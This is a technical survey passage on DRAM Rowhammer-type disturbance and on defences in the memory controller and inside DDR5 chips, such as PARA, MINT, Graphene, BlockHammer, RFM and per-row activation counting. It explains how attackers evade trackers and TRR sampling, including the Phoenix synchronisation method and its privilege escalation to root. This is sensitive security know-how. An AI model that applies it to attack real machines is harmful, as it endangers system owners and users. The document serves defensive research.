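For now, ColumnDisturb is usually too slow to flip bits before a normal refresh. Yüksel and colleagues found flips this fast in only one module, where several cells flipped within 63.6 milliseconds, just inside DDR4's refresh window. But the time to the first flip fell between older and newer chip generations, by a factor of 2.96 on average and 5.06 at most. The researchers expect many more flips within the normal refresh window in future chips.

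This is a serious problem for defences that refresh the rows near an aggressor. At 48 nanoseconds per row, refreshing 3,072 rows would occupy a bank for about 147 microseconds, or 38 DDR5 refresh intervals. Counting activations per row may also fail, because many rows drive the same bitlines and an attacker could probably divide the activations among hundreds of them without any one reaching its limit. *ColumnKeeper* (2026), which proposes defences against ColumnDisturb, notes that earlier techniques mainly address Rowhammer and, more recently, RowPress.

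Faster refresh would protect all the rows, but Yüksel and colleagues estimate that a refresh rate high enough for future chips would reduce system throughput by 42.1% and increase energy use by 67.5%. Refreshing only the rows vulnerable to ColumnDisturb would cut the throughput loss to about 12% and the extra energy to about 18%. ColumnDisturb also undermines schemes that save energy by refreshing strong rows less often, because a row that keeps its data for a long time when idle may lose it much sooner when a program uses other rows on the same bitlines.

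## Defences in the memory controller

A defence inside a DRAM chip has only a small tracker and the time left over in ordinary refresh commands. The memory controller has more room for tracking. It issues every activation, so it can count them all instead of sampling, and it can delay a program's requests while it refreshes a row. A processor maker can use the controller to protect any manufacturer's memory without changing the chips, and can later adjust settings such as the activation limit through firmware, though it cannot change the controller's circuits.

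However, the controller has no information about which rows are neighbours. According to *BlockHammer* (Yağlıkçı, Patel and colleagues, 2021), manufacturers rearrange rows to improve the chip's layout and to replace faulty rows with spares. Spares are especially awkward because each row the controller addresses typically spans eight chips. If one chip uses a spare for its part, the row's neighbours in that chip differ from those in the other seven.

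The controller also cannot use an ordinary refresh command to refresh a chosen row, because the command carries no row number. It can refresh the victim row by opening and closing it, but this occupies the bank for a full row cycle. DDR5 adds a command that lets the controller specify a row, and the chip then finds and refreshes that row's neighbours.

### Refreshing neighbours at random

The 2014 study of DDR3 modules proposed a defence called PARA, for probabilistic adjacent row activation, which needs no tracker at all. *RowHammer* (2016), a summary by the same researchers, gives the procedure:

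1. Whenever the controller closes a row, it makes a random choice that comes up "refresh" with a small probability p.
2. If it does, the controller picks one of the two adjacent rows with equal chance.
3. The controller opens that row, which restores its charge.

Each activation therefore refreshes a particular neighbour with probability p/2. If an attacker activates one aggressor T times, the chance that this neighbour is never refreshed is:

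(1 − p/2)<sup>T</sup> ≈ e<sup>−pT/2</sup>

With p = 0.001 and T = 100,000, the exponent is −50 and the chance is about 2 in 10<sup>22</sup>. The researchers calculate that if the attack continued for a year, the expected number of errors would be 9.4 × 10<sup>−14</sup>.

If 1,000 activations are enough to flip a bit, p must rise to about 0.1 to keep the exponent at −50. The controller then adds one activation for every ten that programs cause, instead of one for every thousand. In simulations by Yağlıkçı and colleagues, PARA slowed an eight-core system by 1.2% when the limit for a single aggressor was about 32,000 activations, and by 21.2% when it was 1,024. Double-sided hammering gives PARA twice as many chances to refresh the victim, and refreshing both neighbours at once doubles them again. Some published settings for p are therefore several times lower.

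The formula also assumes that the attacker hammers T times and then stops. *HiRA* and *Enabling Efficient and Scalable DRAM Read Disturbance Mitigation* (2024) correct this by accounting for repeated attempts. A preventive refresh removes the accumulated disturbance, but the attacker can start again. At p = 0.1, the victim receives a refresh every 20 activations on average, so the 1.4 million activations in a DDR4 refresh window allow about 70,000 attempts. The attacker's chance of success rises by about the same factor, and p must increase to about 0.12 to offset this. Both papers assume, more pessimistically, that each failed attempt uses only one activation.

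PARA fails if an attacker can predict the random choices, if the designer sets p by assuming too high a threshold, or if the controller refreshes the wrong rows. Refreshing only adjacent rows also leaves PARA open to Half-Double.

The 2016 summary suggests that PARA could work inside the DRAM chip instead, where the arrangement of rows is known. But *Probabilistic Tracker Management Policies for Low-Cost and Scalable Rowhammer Mitigation* (2024) points out that only the controller can insert an extra activation at any moment. A chip that selects rows at random has to wait for an opportunity to refresh their neighbours.

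### Why random selection misses some rows

MINT, the random defence inside DRAM, divides activations into fixed-size groups called mitigation windows. It picks one position in each window at random and refreshes the neighbours of the row the program activates at that position. A row can appear in window after window without being picked, a weakness that *Loaded Dice* (Woo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls the non-selection problem.

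Suppose each mitigation window contains 72 activations, and an attacker activates the same 72 rows once in every window. A victim between two of these rows has a 2 in 72 chance of a preventive refresh per window. The chance that it gets none in 500 windows, while each neighbour is activated 500 times, is (1 − 2/72)<sup>500</sup>, or about 1 in 1.3 million. A DDR5 refresh window contains about 8,300 mitigation windows. By this simple calculation, continuous hammering would flip a bit in a given victim with a threshold of 500 after about three minutes on average.

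MINT avoids this by using shorter windows of 24 activations for a threshold of 500 and 11 for a threshold of 250. The shorter the window, the more often the chip needs extra time for preventive refreshes, even when nobody is attacking. In simulations, Woo and colleagues measured average slowdowns of 3.8% and 10.7% at these settings.

Their alternative, PrISM, looks for rows that are sampled repeatedly. For a threshold of 500, it samples seven of the 72 activations in each window. The chip refreshes the neighbours of one sampled row as usual and stores the other six rows in a history covering the last 41 windows. If a newly sampled row is already in the history, the chip queues it for an additional preventive refresh of its neighbours. If the queue fills up, or a row in it receives too many further activations, the chip uses DDR5's back-off signal to request time from the controller.

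A row that appears in every window has, by a rough estimate, more than a 98% chance of being sampled at least once in 41 windows. The next time the chip samples it, the match triggers the extra refresh. Ordinary programs rarely access the same row this regularly.

An attacker can evade the history by rotating through enough rows that each returns only after 42 windows. That requires 42 × 72 = 3,024 rows, which limits the activation budget to about 200 per row in each refresh window. Woo and colleagues searched the patterns between these extremes and calculated that the design protects chips with thresholds down to 499, with an expected 10,000 years between failures in each bank under continuous attack. Attacking 24 banks at once reduces the expected time to 417 years.

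PrISM slowed ordinary programs by 0.2% in simulations and needs 625 bytes of storage per bank. However, a malicious program can deliberately trigger the additional refreshes, making the memory up to 1.68 times slower. The main security analysis does not cover RowPress or ColumnDisturb, though the researchers suggest extensions for both.

### Counting with fewer counters

Counting activations avoids the uncertainty of random selection, but a counter for every row would take a lot of space in the processor. Graphene uses a method called Misra-Gries, which finds the most frequent items in a long sequence with a short table. Each entry holds a row number and a count, and there is one additional counter, called the spillover counter. At each activation, the controller does one of the following:

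- If the row is in the table, it adds one to the row's count.
- If the row is not in the table and some entry's count equals the spillover counter, it replaces that entry's row number with the new one and adds one to the count.
- Otherwise, it adds one to the spillover counter.

For example, if a table has two entries and rows are activated in the order A, A, B, C, C, the first three activations give A a count of 2 and B a count of 1. The first activation of C raises the spillover counter to 1. The second replaces B with C and sets C's count to 2, which is correct.

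A large enough table cannot miss a heavily activated row. Each activation adds one to the sum of all the counters, and no entry's count is below the spillover counter, so after W activations the spillover counter of a table with N entries is at most W/(N + 1). A row outside the table cannot have received more activations than the spillover count, and the count of a row inside it is never too low. Decoy rows that would push an aggressor out of a TRR tracker therefore do not defeat it.

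At a threshold of 4,000 activations, Graphene must act after 2,000, because it clears the table periodically and an attacker could hammer just before and just after a clear. A DDR5 bank that allows 620,000 activations per refresh window therefore needs about 620,000 ÷ 2,000 = 310 entries, close to the 312 that Taneja and Qureshi calculated. The table also needs memory that can compare a row number with all the entries at once. Yağlıkçı and colleagues estimate that 16 banks need 5 kilobytes of this memory for a single-aggressor limit of about 32,000 activations, but 166 kilobytes for a limit of 1,000.

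Hydra keeps most of its counters in a reserved part of the DRAM, and the processor caches some of them. The processor also holds one counter for each group of rows, and Hydra switches to a separate counter for each row only once the group becomes busy. *DAPPER* reports that, for a single-aggressor limit of 1,000, Hydra makes this switch when the group's count reaches 400 and refreshes a row's neighbours when that row's count reaches 500.

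When the switch happens, Hydra has no record of which row caused the activity, so it must treat each row as if it had caused all of it. *ABACuS* (2023) found that a row's count can be too high by up to 396 in this configuration. At a limit of 125, about half of Hydra's preventive refreshes were unnecessary. Fetching counters from DRAM also slows programs. According to *CoMeT* (2024), Hydra's average slowdown rose from 0.85% at a limit of 1,000 to 5.66% at 125, and the worst-affected program slowed by 51%. More storage in the processor helps, but *Scalable and Configurable Tracking for Any Rowhammer Threshold* (2023) puts the amount needed at 186 kilobytes for a threshold of 256 and 1.3 megabytes for a threshold of 16.

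*CoMeT* shares counters between rows differently, using four sets of 512 counters. Each set has its own hash function, which assigns every row to one counter in the set. An activation adds one to all four of the row's counters. Other rows may share some of them, so the lowest of the four is the best estimate. If the counters show 310, 205, 200 and 260, the row has received at most 200 activations. The controller cannot reset shared counters after a preventive refresh without losing count of other rows' activations, so CoMeT keeps a small table of separate counts for recent aggressors.

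*ABACuS* shares counters between banks. Controllers spread neighbouring data across banks, so programs often use the same row number in several banks at about the same time. One counter therefore tracks the same row number in every bank, such as row 700, and records roughly the highest count among them. A system with 16 banks needs one table of counters instead of 16.

None of these methods undercounts activations, so their protection fails only if the limit is too high, the controller refreshes the wrong rows, or the disturbance comes from something other than the number of activations, as in RowPress. An attacker can more easily slow the system down than defeat this protection. *DAPPER* describes access patterns that severely slow systems protected by Hydra, CoMeT or ABACuS. For example, a program can slow a system that uses Hydra if it keeps using rows whose counters are not in the processor's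 cache.

### Slowing down the aggressor

BlockHammer limits how often a row can open instead of making preventive refreshes, so the controller doesn't need to know which rows are adjacent. It estimates each row's activations with a counting Bloom filter, which works much like CoMeT's counters. The filter's four hash functions assign each row to four of 1,024 counters, and the lowest count is the estimate.

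BlockHammer keeps two filters so that clearing one does not erase the record of an aggressor's recent activations. Both filters record every activation, but the controller uses only one at a time to decide which rows to slow down. At regular intervals, it clears that filter and switches to the other, which still holds the counts from the previous period.

Yağlıkçı and colleagues work through a DDR4 example that allows each row 16,384 activations per refresh window. The first 8,192 can come at full speed, which takes 0.38 milliseconds. The controller then spreads the remaining 8,192 over the rest of the 64 milliseconds:

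(64 ms − 0.38 ms) ÷ (16,384 − 8,192) ≈ 7.8 microseconds between activations

The researchers considered every sequence of busy and quiet periods an attacker could use and found none that exceeded the activation limit. This guarantee covers the number of activations, so it protects the data only if the limit is low enough for the weakest row and accounts for RowPress. To cover disturbance from rows up to six positions away, the researchers would reduce the limit for each row to about a quarter of the single-aggressor threshold, instead of half.

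BlockHammer could slow harmless programs, because a quiet row may share all its counters with busy ones and the controller would then delay it by mistake. To avoid delaying the same row repeatedly, BlockHammer changes its hash functions whenever it clears a filter. In the simulations, only about 0.01% of activations were delayed by mistake, for at most 7.6 microseconds.

This figure does not include rows that ordinary programs really do activate often. The busiest row in the researchers' ordinary programs received 314 activations in 64 milliseconds, far below 8,192. But if the limit were 500 activations and the delays began at 250, the controller would slow that row too, and the same formula would give a delay of 256 microseconds per activation. Average slowdown was still below 0.6% at a single-aggressor threshold of 1,024, the lowest the researchers tested. Woo and colleagues warn that at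 double-sided thresholds below 1,000, throttling can slow programs considerably or take up a lot of chip area.

BlockHammer also limits how many memory requests a suspected program can have in progress. While one program was hammering, this limit and the delays made the other programs 45% faster on average than on an unprotected system. The benefit depends on identifying the attacking program correctly. *Nethammer* (2018) showed that an attacker can cause Rowhammer bit flips by sending network requests, in which case BlockHammer would slow down the server under attack.

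### Intel's pseudo-TRR

PARA, Graphene, Hydra, CoMeT, ABACuS and BlockHammer are research designs, and no processor maker appears to have announced a product that uses them under those names. Intel's pseudo-TRR (pTRR) has shipped, first in the Ivy Bridge EP family of DDR3 server processors. According to Frigo and colleagues' summary of Intel's documentation, pTRR refreshes victim rows when activations exceed the limit given in the memory module's settings. If the settings give no limit, the system doubles the refresh rate instead.

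Frigo and colleagues checked this on a Xeon E5-2620 v2 by overwriting the setting in a DDR3 module. When they changed it to "untested", refresh delays became twice as frequent, as documented. Most of their DDR4 modules had the setting "unlimited", so the controller had no limit to enforce. The researchers believe controller defences became largely dormant because manufacturers claimed the chips could protect themselves.

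*Nethammer* offers some evidence that pTRR also worked with DDR4. The same memory had bit flips with a desktop Core i7-6700K, but with a Xeon E5-1630 v4 it had none in directly adjacent rows. In rows further away, the number of flips did not differ significantly between the processors. Either pTRR refreshed only the nearest rows, or some true neighbours had row numbers that the controller did not expect. Other differences between the processors may also have contributed.

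In July 2026, Intel's *Rowhammer and the Responsibility of Platform Leadership* (2026) confirmed that the company had deployed pTRR "where supported", but did not list the processors. Cojocar and Leong (2026), in Intel's more technical article *Rowhammer*, describe the use of pTRR "at scale" and say its main difficulties are rearranged and repaired rows. Because of these, the controller may correctly detect an aggressor but refresh a row that only appears to be next to it. Intel tests how often this happens and works with memory manufacturers to get more accurate maps, but the article gives no error rates.

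The article also leaves unclear how pTRR selects rows. Cojocar and Leong cite a patent on "probabilistic" row repair, which suggests random refreshes similar to PARA's. The older documentation instead describes a limit on activations. Intel may have used different methods in different processors. Without a published design, outsiders cannot calculate pTRR's chance of failure as they can for PARA.

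## DDR5's defences and the attacks on them

In DDR5, the memory controller can send a refresh management (RFM) command, which gives the DRAM chip extra time for preventive refreshes. DDR5 chips also have on-die ECC and a more thorough form of target row refresh (TRR) than DDR4 chips. Researchers still flipped bits in one DDR5 module in 2024 and in 15 more a year later, using processors of a type that does not appear to send RFM commands.

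### How refresh management works

TRR works during ordinary refresh commands, which leave it too little time as thresholds fall. The DDR5 standard added the RFM command to give the chip's defence separate time, as Taneja and Qureshi (2025) explain in *RogueRFM*. The GDDR6 and HBM3 standards also include RFM.

The controller keeps a separate count for each bank and compares it with two levels:

1. Whenever the controller activates a row in the bank, it adds one to the count.
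2. At the first level, an RFM command is due. The controller should send one but may wait for a convenient moment.
3. At the second, higher level, the controller must stop activating rows in that bank until it has sent an RFM or ordinary refresh command.
4. During an RFM command, the chip can refresh the neighbours of rows that its tracker suspects. The controller then lowers the count, as it also does after an ordinary refresh.

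The standard calls these levels the initial and maximum management thresholds. They limit the activity of a whole bank and are not directly related to a row's Rowhammer threshold. The module's settings chip stores both values and a flag indicating whether the module requires RFM.

RFM only ensures that the chip has time to run its defence, in proportion to the number of activations. It does not detect attacks, because a program that opens 1,000 different rows once each raises the count as much as one that opens a single row 1,000 times.

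### RFM under heavy hammering

Suppose the first level is 32, the second is 96, and each RFM or ordinary refresh command lowers the count by 32. An attacker hammers one bank at full speed, making 73 activations per refresh interval.

The activation count reaches 32 after 32 × 48 nanoseconds, or about 1.5 microseconds. Over a refresh interval, the attacker's activations add 73 to the count and the ordinary refresh subtracts 32, which leaves 41 for RFM to remove. The controller must send 41 ÷ 32, or about 1.3, RFM commands per interval, so it sends about 10,500 per refresh window. The true number would be slightly lower, because each command occupies the bank and leaves less time for hammering. The chip gets one opportunity for preventive refreshes per 32 activations instead of one per 73.

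A controller that always waited for the second level would not send fewer RFM commands in the long run. The count would reach 96 during the second interval, and from then on the controller would have to send them at the same average rate as if it had not waited.

The result depends heavily on the first level. If it were 80 and each refresh lowered the count by 80, no RFM command would fall due from the attacker's 73 activations between refreshes, as long as refreshes came on time. But DDR5 lets the controller postpone four refreshes, which leaves time for 365 activations between one refresh and the next. RFM would then fall due four times, so it also limits the danger from postponed refreshes.

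### Adaptive and directed refresh management

Adaptive refresh management lets the controller choose between levels. A lower level gives the chip more time for its defences and leaves programs less time to use memory. In the example, lowering the first level from 32 to 16 would raise the number of RFM commands per interval from 1.3 to about 3.6.

The directed refresh management (DRFM) command lets a defence in the memory controller, such as PARA, specify an aggressor row without knowing the row layout. Qureshi and colleagues point out that each command takes 410 nanoseconds and that the standard allows only one every two refresh intervals. An attacker can make up to 146 activations in those two intervals. At a threshold of 4,000, PARA needs to act on one activation in 200, which DRFM can manage on average. At a threshold of 2,000, it needs to act on one in 100, which is more often than DRFM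 allows.

The chip stores the row number that the controller has marked until the DRFM command arrives. Cojocar and Leong note that the standard does not clearly define what a bank should do if it has no stored number, so the chip may end up choosing the row itself. DDR5 also does not allow a system to use DRFM and per-row activation counting at the same time.

### What a tracker can guarantee

Ordinary RFM still relies on the chip's tracker to identify the right row. If the tracker contains only decoys, the chip will use the extra time to refresh the decoys' neighbours.

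Manufacturers have published some newer trackers, but Qureshi and colleagues do not consider them secure. They calculate that Samsung's DSAC, when designed for a threshold of 2,000, would let a Blacksmith pattern activate a row 9,000 times without a preventive refresh. SK Hynix claims that its PAT design fails 30% less often than TRR, but attackers can defeat TRR within minutes, so this improvement gives little protection.

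MINT, a random tracker developed by Qureshi and colleagues, is tiny but has a calculable guarantee. It solves two problems with using PARA's method inside a chip. Suppose the chip selects each activation with a probability of 1 in 73 and stores the row until the next refresh command. A later selection can overwrite an earlier one, so a row selected at the start of the interval has only a 37% chance of remaining in the tracker. The chip also selects nothing in 37% of full intervals.

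MINT instead randomly picks one of the 73 activation slots in each refresh interval before the interval begins. At the next refresh command, it refreshes the neighbours of the row activated in that slot. Every activation has the same chance of being selected, and a full interval always produces one selection. The tracker needs only four bytes per bank.

Ordinary double-sided hammering fails against MINT. If the two aggressors fill all 73 positions, the chip must select one of them, so it refreshes their shared victim at every command. An attacker does better by activating 73 different rows once each per interval.

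How many activations could one of these rows receive without a preventive refresh of its neighbours? For any number T, the chance that this happens to a particular row during one refresh window is approximately:

(1 − 1/73)<sup>T</sup> × [1 + (8,192 − T)/73] × (1 − T/8,192)

The first factor is the chance that T consecutive activations all escape selection. The second accounts for repeated attempts, since the attacker can start again after each preventive refresh. The third accounts for the ordinary refresh, which reaches every row once per window and may interrupt the sequence.

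For T = 2,763, these factors are about 2.8 × 10<sup>−17</sup>, 75 and 0.66. Multiplying them together, and then by the 73 rows under attack, gives about 10<sup>−13</sup> expected failures per refresh window. With 32-millisecond windows, that is one failure per bank in roughly 10,000 years of continuous hammering, which is the target Qureshi and colleagues set. They compare this to the rate of naturally occurring errors. If 32 banks are attacked at once, the expected time to a failure falls to about 300 years.

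The design must also withstand attacks like Half-Double, which use preventive refreshes to disturb rows further away. Qureshi and colleagues therefore add a 74th choice, which makes the chip refresh rows further from the aggressor it selected last. This makes the other choices slightly less likely and raises the guaranteed limit from 2,763 to 2,800 activations.

In double-sided hammering, selecting either aggressor protects the victim between them. The limit of 2,800 therefore applies to both aggressors together, or 1,400 each:

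| Tracker | How it chooses a row | Entries per bank | Lowest double-sided threshold it can protect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idealised per-row counters | Highest count of all rows | 128,000 | 623 |
| Mithril | Highest count in a partial table | 677 | 1,400 |
| MINT | Random position chosen in advance | 1 | 1,400 |
| PARA inside DRAM | Random choice at each activation | 1 | 3,732 |
| PARFM | Random choice from a stored list | 73 | 4,096 |

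Postponed refreshes would break this guarantee. If the controller delays four of them, an attacker can use the first 73 activations on decoys and the remaining 292 to hammer freely. Qureshi and colleagues calculate that such an attack on PARFM could activate one row nearly half a million times in a window without any preventive refresh. They add a queue that lets MINT handle delayed refreshes, which raises its limit to 1,482 activations per aggressor. With RFM, MINT can protect chips with thresholds as low as 356.

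Even without RFM, the limit of 1,482 is well below the 5,000 to 12,000 activations cited for current DDR5 chips. If a chip made preventive refreshes only at every second refresh command, the limit would roughly double but still be below that range. The calculation assumes truly unpredictable random numbers and leaves out RowPress. Still, it suggests that current DDR5 chips could resist ordinary Rowhammer without extra time for preventive refreshes if they used the time they already have well.

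### Do processors send RFM commands?

In *McSee*, Jattke, Marazzi and colleagues (2025) placed a small adapter board between a DDR5 module and its slot, connected a fast oscilloscope to the command wires, and wrote software that translated the recorded voltages into DRAM commands. Unlike an FPGA test board, this method shows what an ordinary processor's memory controller does.

The team first examined the settings of 30 DDR5 modules. Jattke (2025) reports in his doctoral thesis, *System-level Evaluation of Advanced Rowhammer Attacks on Deployed Mitigations*, that 19 contained valid RFM levels but only one was marked as requiring RFM. The abstract of *McSee* instead puts the share requiring RFM at a third. The lower figure is more credible because the artifact appendix by Jattke and colleagues also gives it and explains how to reproduce it from each module's settings.

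The researchers then hammered an SK Hynix module that listed RFM levels, using three desktop processors: an Intel Core i7-12700K (Alder Lake), a Core i7-13700K (Raptor Lake) and an AMD Ryzen 7 7700X (Zen 4). They tried single-sided and double-sided patterns, recorded the commands for five milliseconds at a time and found no RFM commands. They repeated the test with the module that required RFM and again found none.

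If the module's first threshold is high, timely refreshes can keep the activation count below it, so the absence of an RFM command is weaker evidence that the processor does not use RFM. But Jattke expected all the patterns to trigger RFM, and he concludes that these processors do not use it. He suspects that manufacturers wanted to avoid adding a counter for every bank or losing speed.

AMD's notice on *ZenHammer* recommends processors whose controllers "support" RFM, and its list includes the Ryzen 7000 series and therefore the 7700X that *McSee* tested. This is compatible with *McSee*'s finding, since a controller may be able to send RFM commands that the firmware never enables. AMD also lists its fourth-generation EPYC server processors, but *McSee* did not test them, so it remains unclear whether cloud servers use RFM.

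The wording of the standard may have contributed to the gap. *Understanding the Security Benefits and Overheads of Emerging Industry Solutions* (Canpolat, Yağlıkçı and colleagues, 2024) describes the earlier DDR5 rules as advising controllers to send RFM periodically. Most of the modules Jattke examined do not require RFM, so a processor maker can leave it out and the processor will still work with them as specified.

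### Intel's random refreshes

The recordings did show another defence on the Raptor Lake processor. The controller occasionally opened rows beside the aggressors, even though the test program never used those rows. This was a form of pseudo-TRR (pTRR), which earlier researchers had found in Intel server processors. Jattke and colleagues saw no sign of it on the Alder Lake processor.

To measure how often the controller acted, the team hammered a pair of rows 8,192 times, repeated this 512 times per recording and made four recordings. The number of extra activations was consistent with the controller acting at random with a probability of 0.091%, or about one in 1,100. When the researchers hammered four banks in turn, the probability was nearly the same for each bank, so an attacker could not weaken the protection by spreading the attack across banks. The controller also refreshed the physically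 adjacent rows on Micron modules, which rearrange their rows in a known way.

Intel had not published the probability, but this measurement let Jattke and colleagues estimate how much protection pTRR provides. They calculate that, against pTRR alone, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of success within an hour at a threshold of 13,200 activations, within a day at 16,700 and within a week at 18,800. These figures match a calculation that assumes one attempt per refresh window. An attacker who started again after every preventive refresh could make hundreds of attempts per window, so the real times could be much shorter.

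pTRR works together with the chip's own defences. *McSee* adapted Blacksmith to Raptor Lake and ran it for 12 hours without flipping any bits in the DDR5 modules it tested. This is encouraging, but the project summary leaves it unclear whether Intel systems are safe, because that also depends on TRR designs the project had not yet studied.

Both Intel processors also used a finer-grained refresh mode when the memory was busy, with refresh commands 1.95 microseconds apart instead of 3.9. TRR can then act more often, which leaves an attacker less time between refreshes. Zen 4 had neither this mode nor pTRR, which may make it an easier platform to attack.

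### On-die ECC

On-die ECC in DDR5 adds 8 check bits to every 128-bit word of data, enough to correct one wrong bit. Manufacturers added it mainly to deal with occasional weak cells in dense memory. Jattke's team confirmed from data sheets that at least 23 of its 30 modules had on-die ECC.

If Rowhammer flips one bit in a word, the chip sends the correct data when a program reads the word, but it does not write the correction back to the cells. Refresh does not repair them either, so the error lasts until a program writes new data to the word or until scrubbing, a slow background check of the whole memory, reaches it. A full round of scrubbing typically takes about a day. Joshua Berkowitz also notes in his account of Phoenix that the error-correcting code corrects stored errors only during certain operations or after long intervals.

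An attacker can therefore flip one bit in a word and a second one later. The code cannot reliably detect two errors in the same word, and may "correct" a third bit that was right, much as SECDED can after three errors.

On-die ECC works well against the first few flips in a DRAM row but becomes much weaker as an attacker causes more, because two flips are then more likely to land in the same word. If a chip's part of a row holds 8,192 data bits, it contains 64 words. Three flips at random positions have about a 5% chance of putting at least two in the same word, and ten flips have about a 52% chance.

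On-die ECC still makes attacks harder and may explain some tests in which researchers saw no bit flips, but it cannot guarantee protection. The Hacker News' *RowHammer Attack* (2025) quotes the ETH Zurich researchers behind Phoenix as saying they had proved that on-die ECC does not stop Rowhammer.

### The first DDR5 flips

In *ZenHammer*, Jattke and colleagues reported the first bit flips on a DDR5 module. They tested ten modules on a Zen 4 processor and flipped bits in only one, a 16-gigabyte Samsung module. The team later flipped bits in the same type of module during the *McSee* experiments.

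The result showed that DDR5 was not immune, but the same program, which flipped bits in most of the team's DDR4 modules, flipped none in the other nine DDR5 modules. Later measurements by Gloor and colleagues made it unlikely that stronger cells were the reason. Since the Zen 4 processor sent no RFM commands and did not use pTRR, the main protection had to come from inside the chips. Researchers still had to find out how the new TRR designs selected rows to refresh.

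### Phoenix and the intervals DDR5 watches less closely

Marazzi, Jattke and colleagues worked out when chips from SK Hynix sampled activations, then designed patterns to avoid detection. They used FPGA boards that gave them exact control over the commands sent to the chips. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* describes the boards, which the engineering company Antmicro built for server and laptop modules.

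The new TRR has far fewer gaps than the DDR4 designs, and Marazzi and colleagues found these gaps spread over many refresh intervals. According to WhatPSU's *New Phoenix Rowhammer Attack Bypasses On-Die ECC in SK Hynix DDR5 Modules*, the sampling repeats every 128 intervals, and the chip samples only lightly in the first two of the cycle's four parts. An attacker who hammers at these times is more likely to avoid the tracker.

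A cycle of 128 intervals lasts about half a millisecond, so 64 cycles fit into one refresh window. At a threshold of 10,000, the attacker needs to activate each of the two aggressors only about 156 times per cycle, which takes little more than four intervals at full speed. Even if the chip monitored most of the cycle closely, a program that always hit a small gap in the monitoring would have enough time.

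A program on an ordinary computer has difficulty staying in the gap. As in earlier attacks, it detects refresh commands by timing its own memory requests, but it sometimes misses one. It then falls one interval behind and hammers when the chip monitors accesses more closely. Existing synchronisation methods were good enough for short patterns, but Phoenix uses two long ones, spanning 128 and 2,608 refresh intervals.

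A program that detects 99.9% of refresh commands has an 88% chance of following 128 in a row without a mistake, but only a 7% chance of following 2,608. A refresh window contains 8,192, so one error near the beginning could waste most of the attempt.

Phoenix solves this with a method called self-correcting synchronisation. Refresh commands come at a steady pace, so if the gap between two detected commands is unusually long, the program has missed one. It then moves its pattern forward to the correct interval and continues hammering. The program can miss some refreshes as long as it notices each mistake soon enough.

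The attack flipped bits in all 15 SK Hynix modules tested. WhatPSU dates the modules to between late 2021 and late 2024. Marazzi and colleagues found that some were vulnerable to the shorter pattern and others only to the longer one. Fuzzing with short patterns would probably have missed the second group, so a module's resistance to Blacksmith was poor evidence that it was safe.

Marazzi and colleagues also used the flips to give an ordinary program root access, which means full control of the operating system, on a production DDR5 computer with default settings. The attack took as little as 109 seconds. Attempts to steal a cryptographic key or alter the program that grants administrator rights did not succeed on every module, but the researchers found a way to read and write arbitrary memory on all 15, with attack times between about five seconds and seven minutes.

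Google attributes the weakness to insufficient randomness in TRR and the limits of error correction. This fits the comparison with MINT, where a small tracker can be secure if its choices are unpredictable. A longer schedule only takes attackers longer to discover. Google also warns that encrypting memory offers no useful protection unless the system can cryptographically verify that nobody has changed the data.

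The Phoenix results come from one manufacturer's memory and one family of AMD processors. Samsung and Micron may use different TRR designs, which could be stronger or have different weaknesses. Intel's pTRR would add refreshes that an attacker using Phoenix cannot predict. AMD has responded with the firmware changes described earlier.

Phoenix also leaves open how well DDR5 would resist Rowhammer if processors sent RFM commands. These would give the chip more chances to refresh a victim row and would disrupt the current attack's timing. But an attacker who learned the new schedule could look for gaps again, unless the chip also had a tracker with unpredictable choices.

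## Per-row activation counting and the back-off signal

A chip that counts the activations of every row can identify aggressors without guessing. In April 2024, JEDEC added this method to the DDR5 standard as per-row activation counting (PRAC). The same update lets a chip interrupt the memory controller when a count becomes dangerous, so the chip no longer depends on spare time in ordinary refresh commands. Researchers found serious flaws in early designs, but they have calculated that the repaired versions can protect chips with thresholds far below any measured so far.

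### From Panopticon to the DDR5 standard

The idea of per-row counters is as old as Rowhammer research. *Chronus* (Canpolat, Yağlıkçı and colleagues, 2025) lists the 2014 study of DDR3 modules among the works that discussed it. Finding room for so many counters was difficult because the fast memory used for trackers takes up a lot of chip area. *Panopticon* (Bennett, Saroiu and colleagues, 2021) proposed storing the counters in DRAM cells instead, where the circuits that select a row also select its counter. For DDR4, Panopticon uses an existing alert pin to stop the controller, so only the DRAM has to change.

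Panopticon came from a Microsoft project to secure the memory of its Azure cloud servers. Saroiu explains in *Six Years of Rowhammer* that concern about attacks by nation states led the team to the design. Memory manufacturers were interested too. In *MOAT*, Qureshi and Qazi (2024) cite a 2023 paper from SK Hynix whose title lists "per-row hammer tracking" among the features of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip.

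JEDEC's update specifies the counters, the alert signal and the timings. Manufacturers decide how a chip selects the rows to refresh and exactly when it raises an alert. Qureshi and Qazi warn that using PRAC does not by itself make a chip secure.

### A counter for every row

An ordinary tracker needs more entries as the Rowhammer threshold falls. In *SALT*, Qureshi (2026) calculates that a Graphene-style table would need 2,486 entries per bank at a threshold of 500. That would take about 8.4 kilobytes of fast memory, which is too much for a DRAM chip.

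When every row has a counter, the number of counters does not depend on the threshold. Activating a decoy raises only the decoy's count and cannot erase an aggressor's count. An attacker using many-sided hammering therefore gains nothing by activating more rows than a tracker could hold.

The counters need surprisingly little storage. Lin, Woo and colleagues (2025), in *CnC-PRAC*, consider a bank with 64K rows, or 65,536, and a one-byte counter for each:

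65,536 rows × 1 byte = 64 KB per bank

In a chip that holds one kilobyte of each row, one-byte counters take up as much space as 64 rows, or about 0.1% of the bank. A 16-gigabit chip with 32 such banks needs two megabytes of counters. One byte can count only to 255, which suits a threshold of about 256. At a threshold of 4,800, each counter needs 13 bits, which raises the storage per bank from 64 KB to 104 KB. The circuits that update the counters take up further area.

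### From activation to preventive refresh

With PRAC, a row goes through the following cycle:

1. The controller opens the row and reads or writes data.
2. The controller sends a precharge command. Before the chip closes the row, it reads the row's counter, adds one and writes the new count back.
3. If the count has reached a limit called the back-off threshold, the chip raises the alert signal about 5 nanoseconds after the precharge command.
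4. The controller may continue normally for up to 180 nanoseconds, long enough to activate rows in the same bank three times.
5. The controller then sends one, two or four RFM commands, depending on a setting chosen in advance. Each takes 350 nanoseconds, and all the banks on the channel have to wait.
6. During each command, the chip refreshes the two nearest rows on both sides of one aggressor and resets the aggressor's counter.
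7. The chip cannot raise another alert until the controller has made at least one, two or four more activations. This number equals the number of RFM commands per alert.

According to *QPRAC* (Woo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the standard allows 180 nanoseconds before the controller must stop because the alert pin also reports other problems, such as data transmission errors. The controller needs that time to read a register in the chip and find the cause. The whole process takes 530 nanoseconds with one RFM command and 1,580 with four.

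The counter update also changes the basic timings of the memory. *PVAC* gives these values for DDR5-4800:

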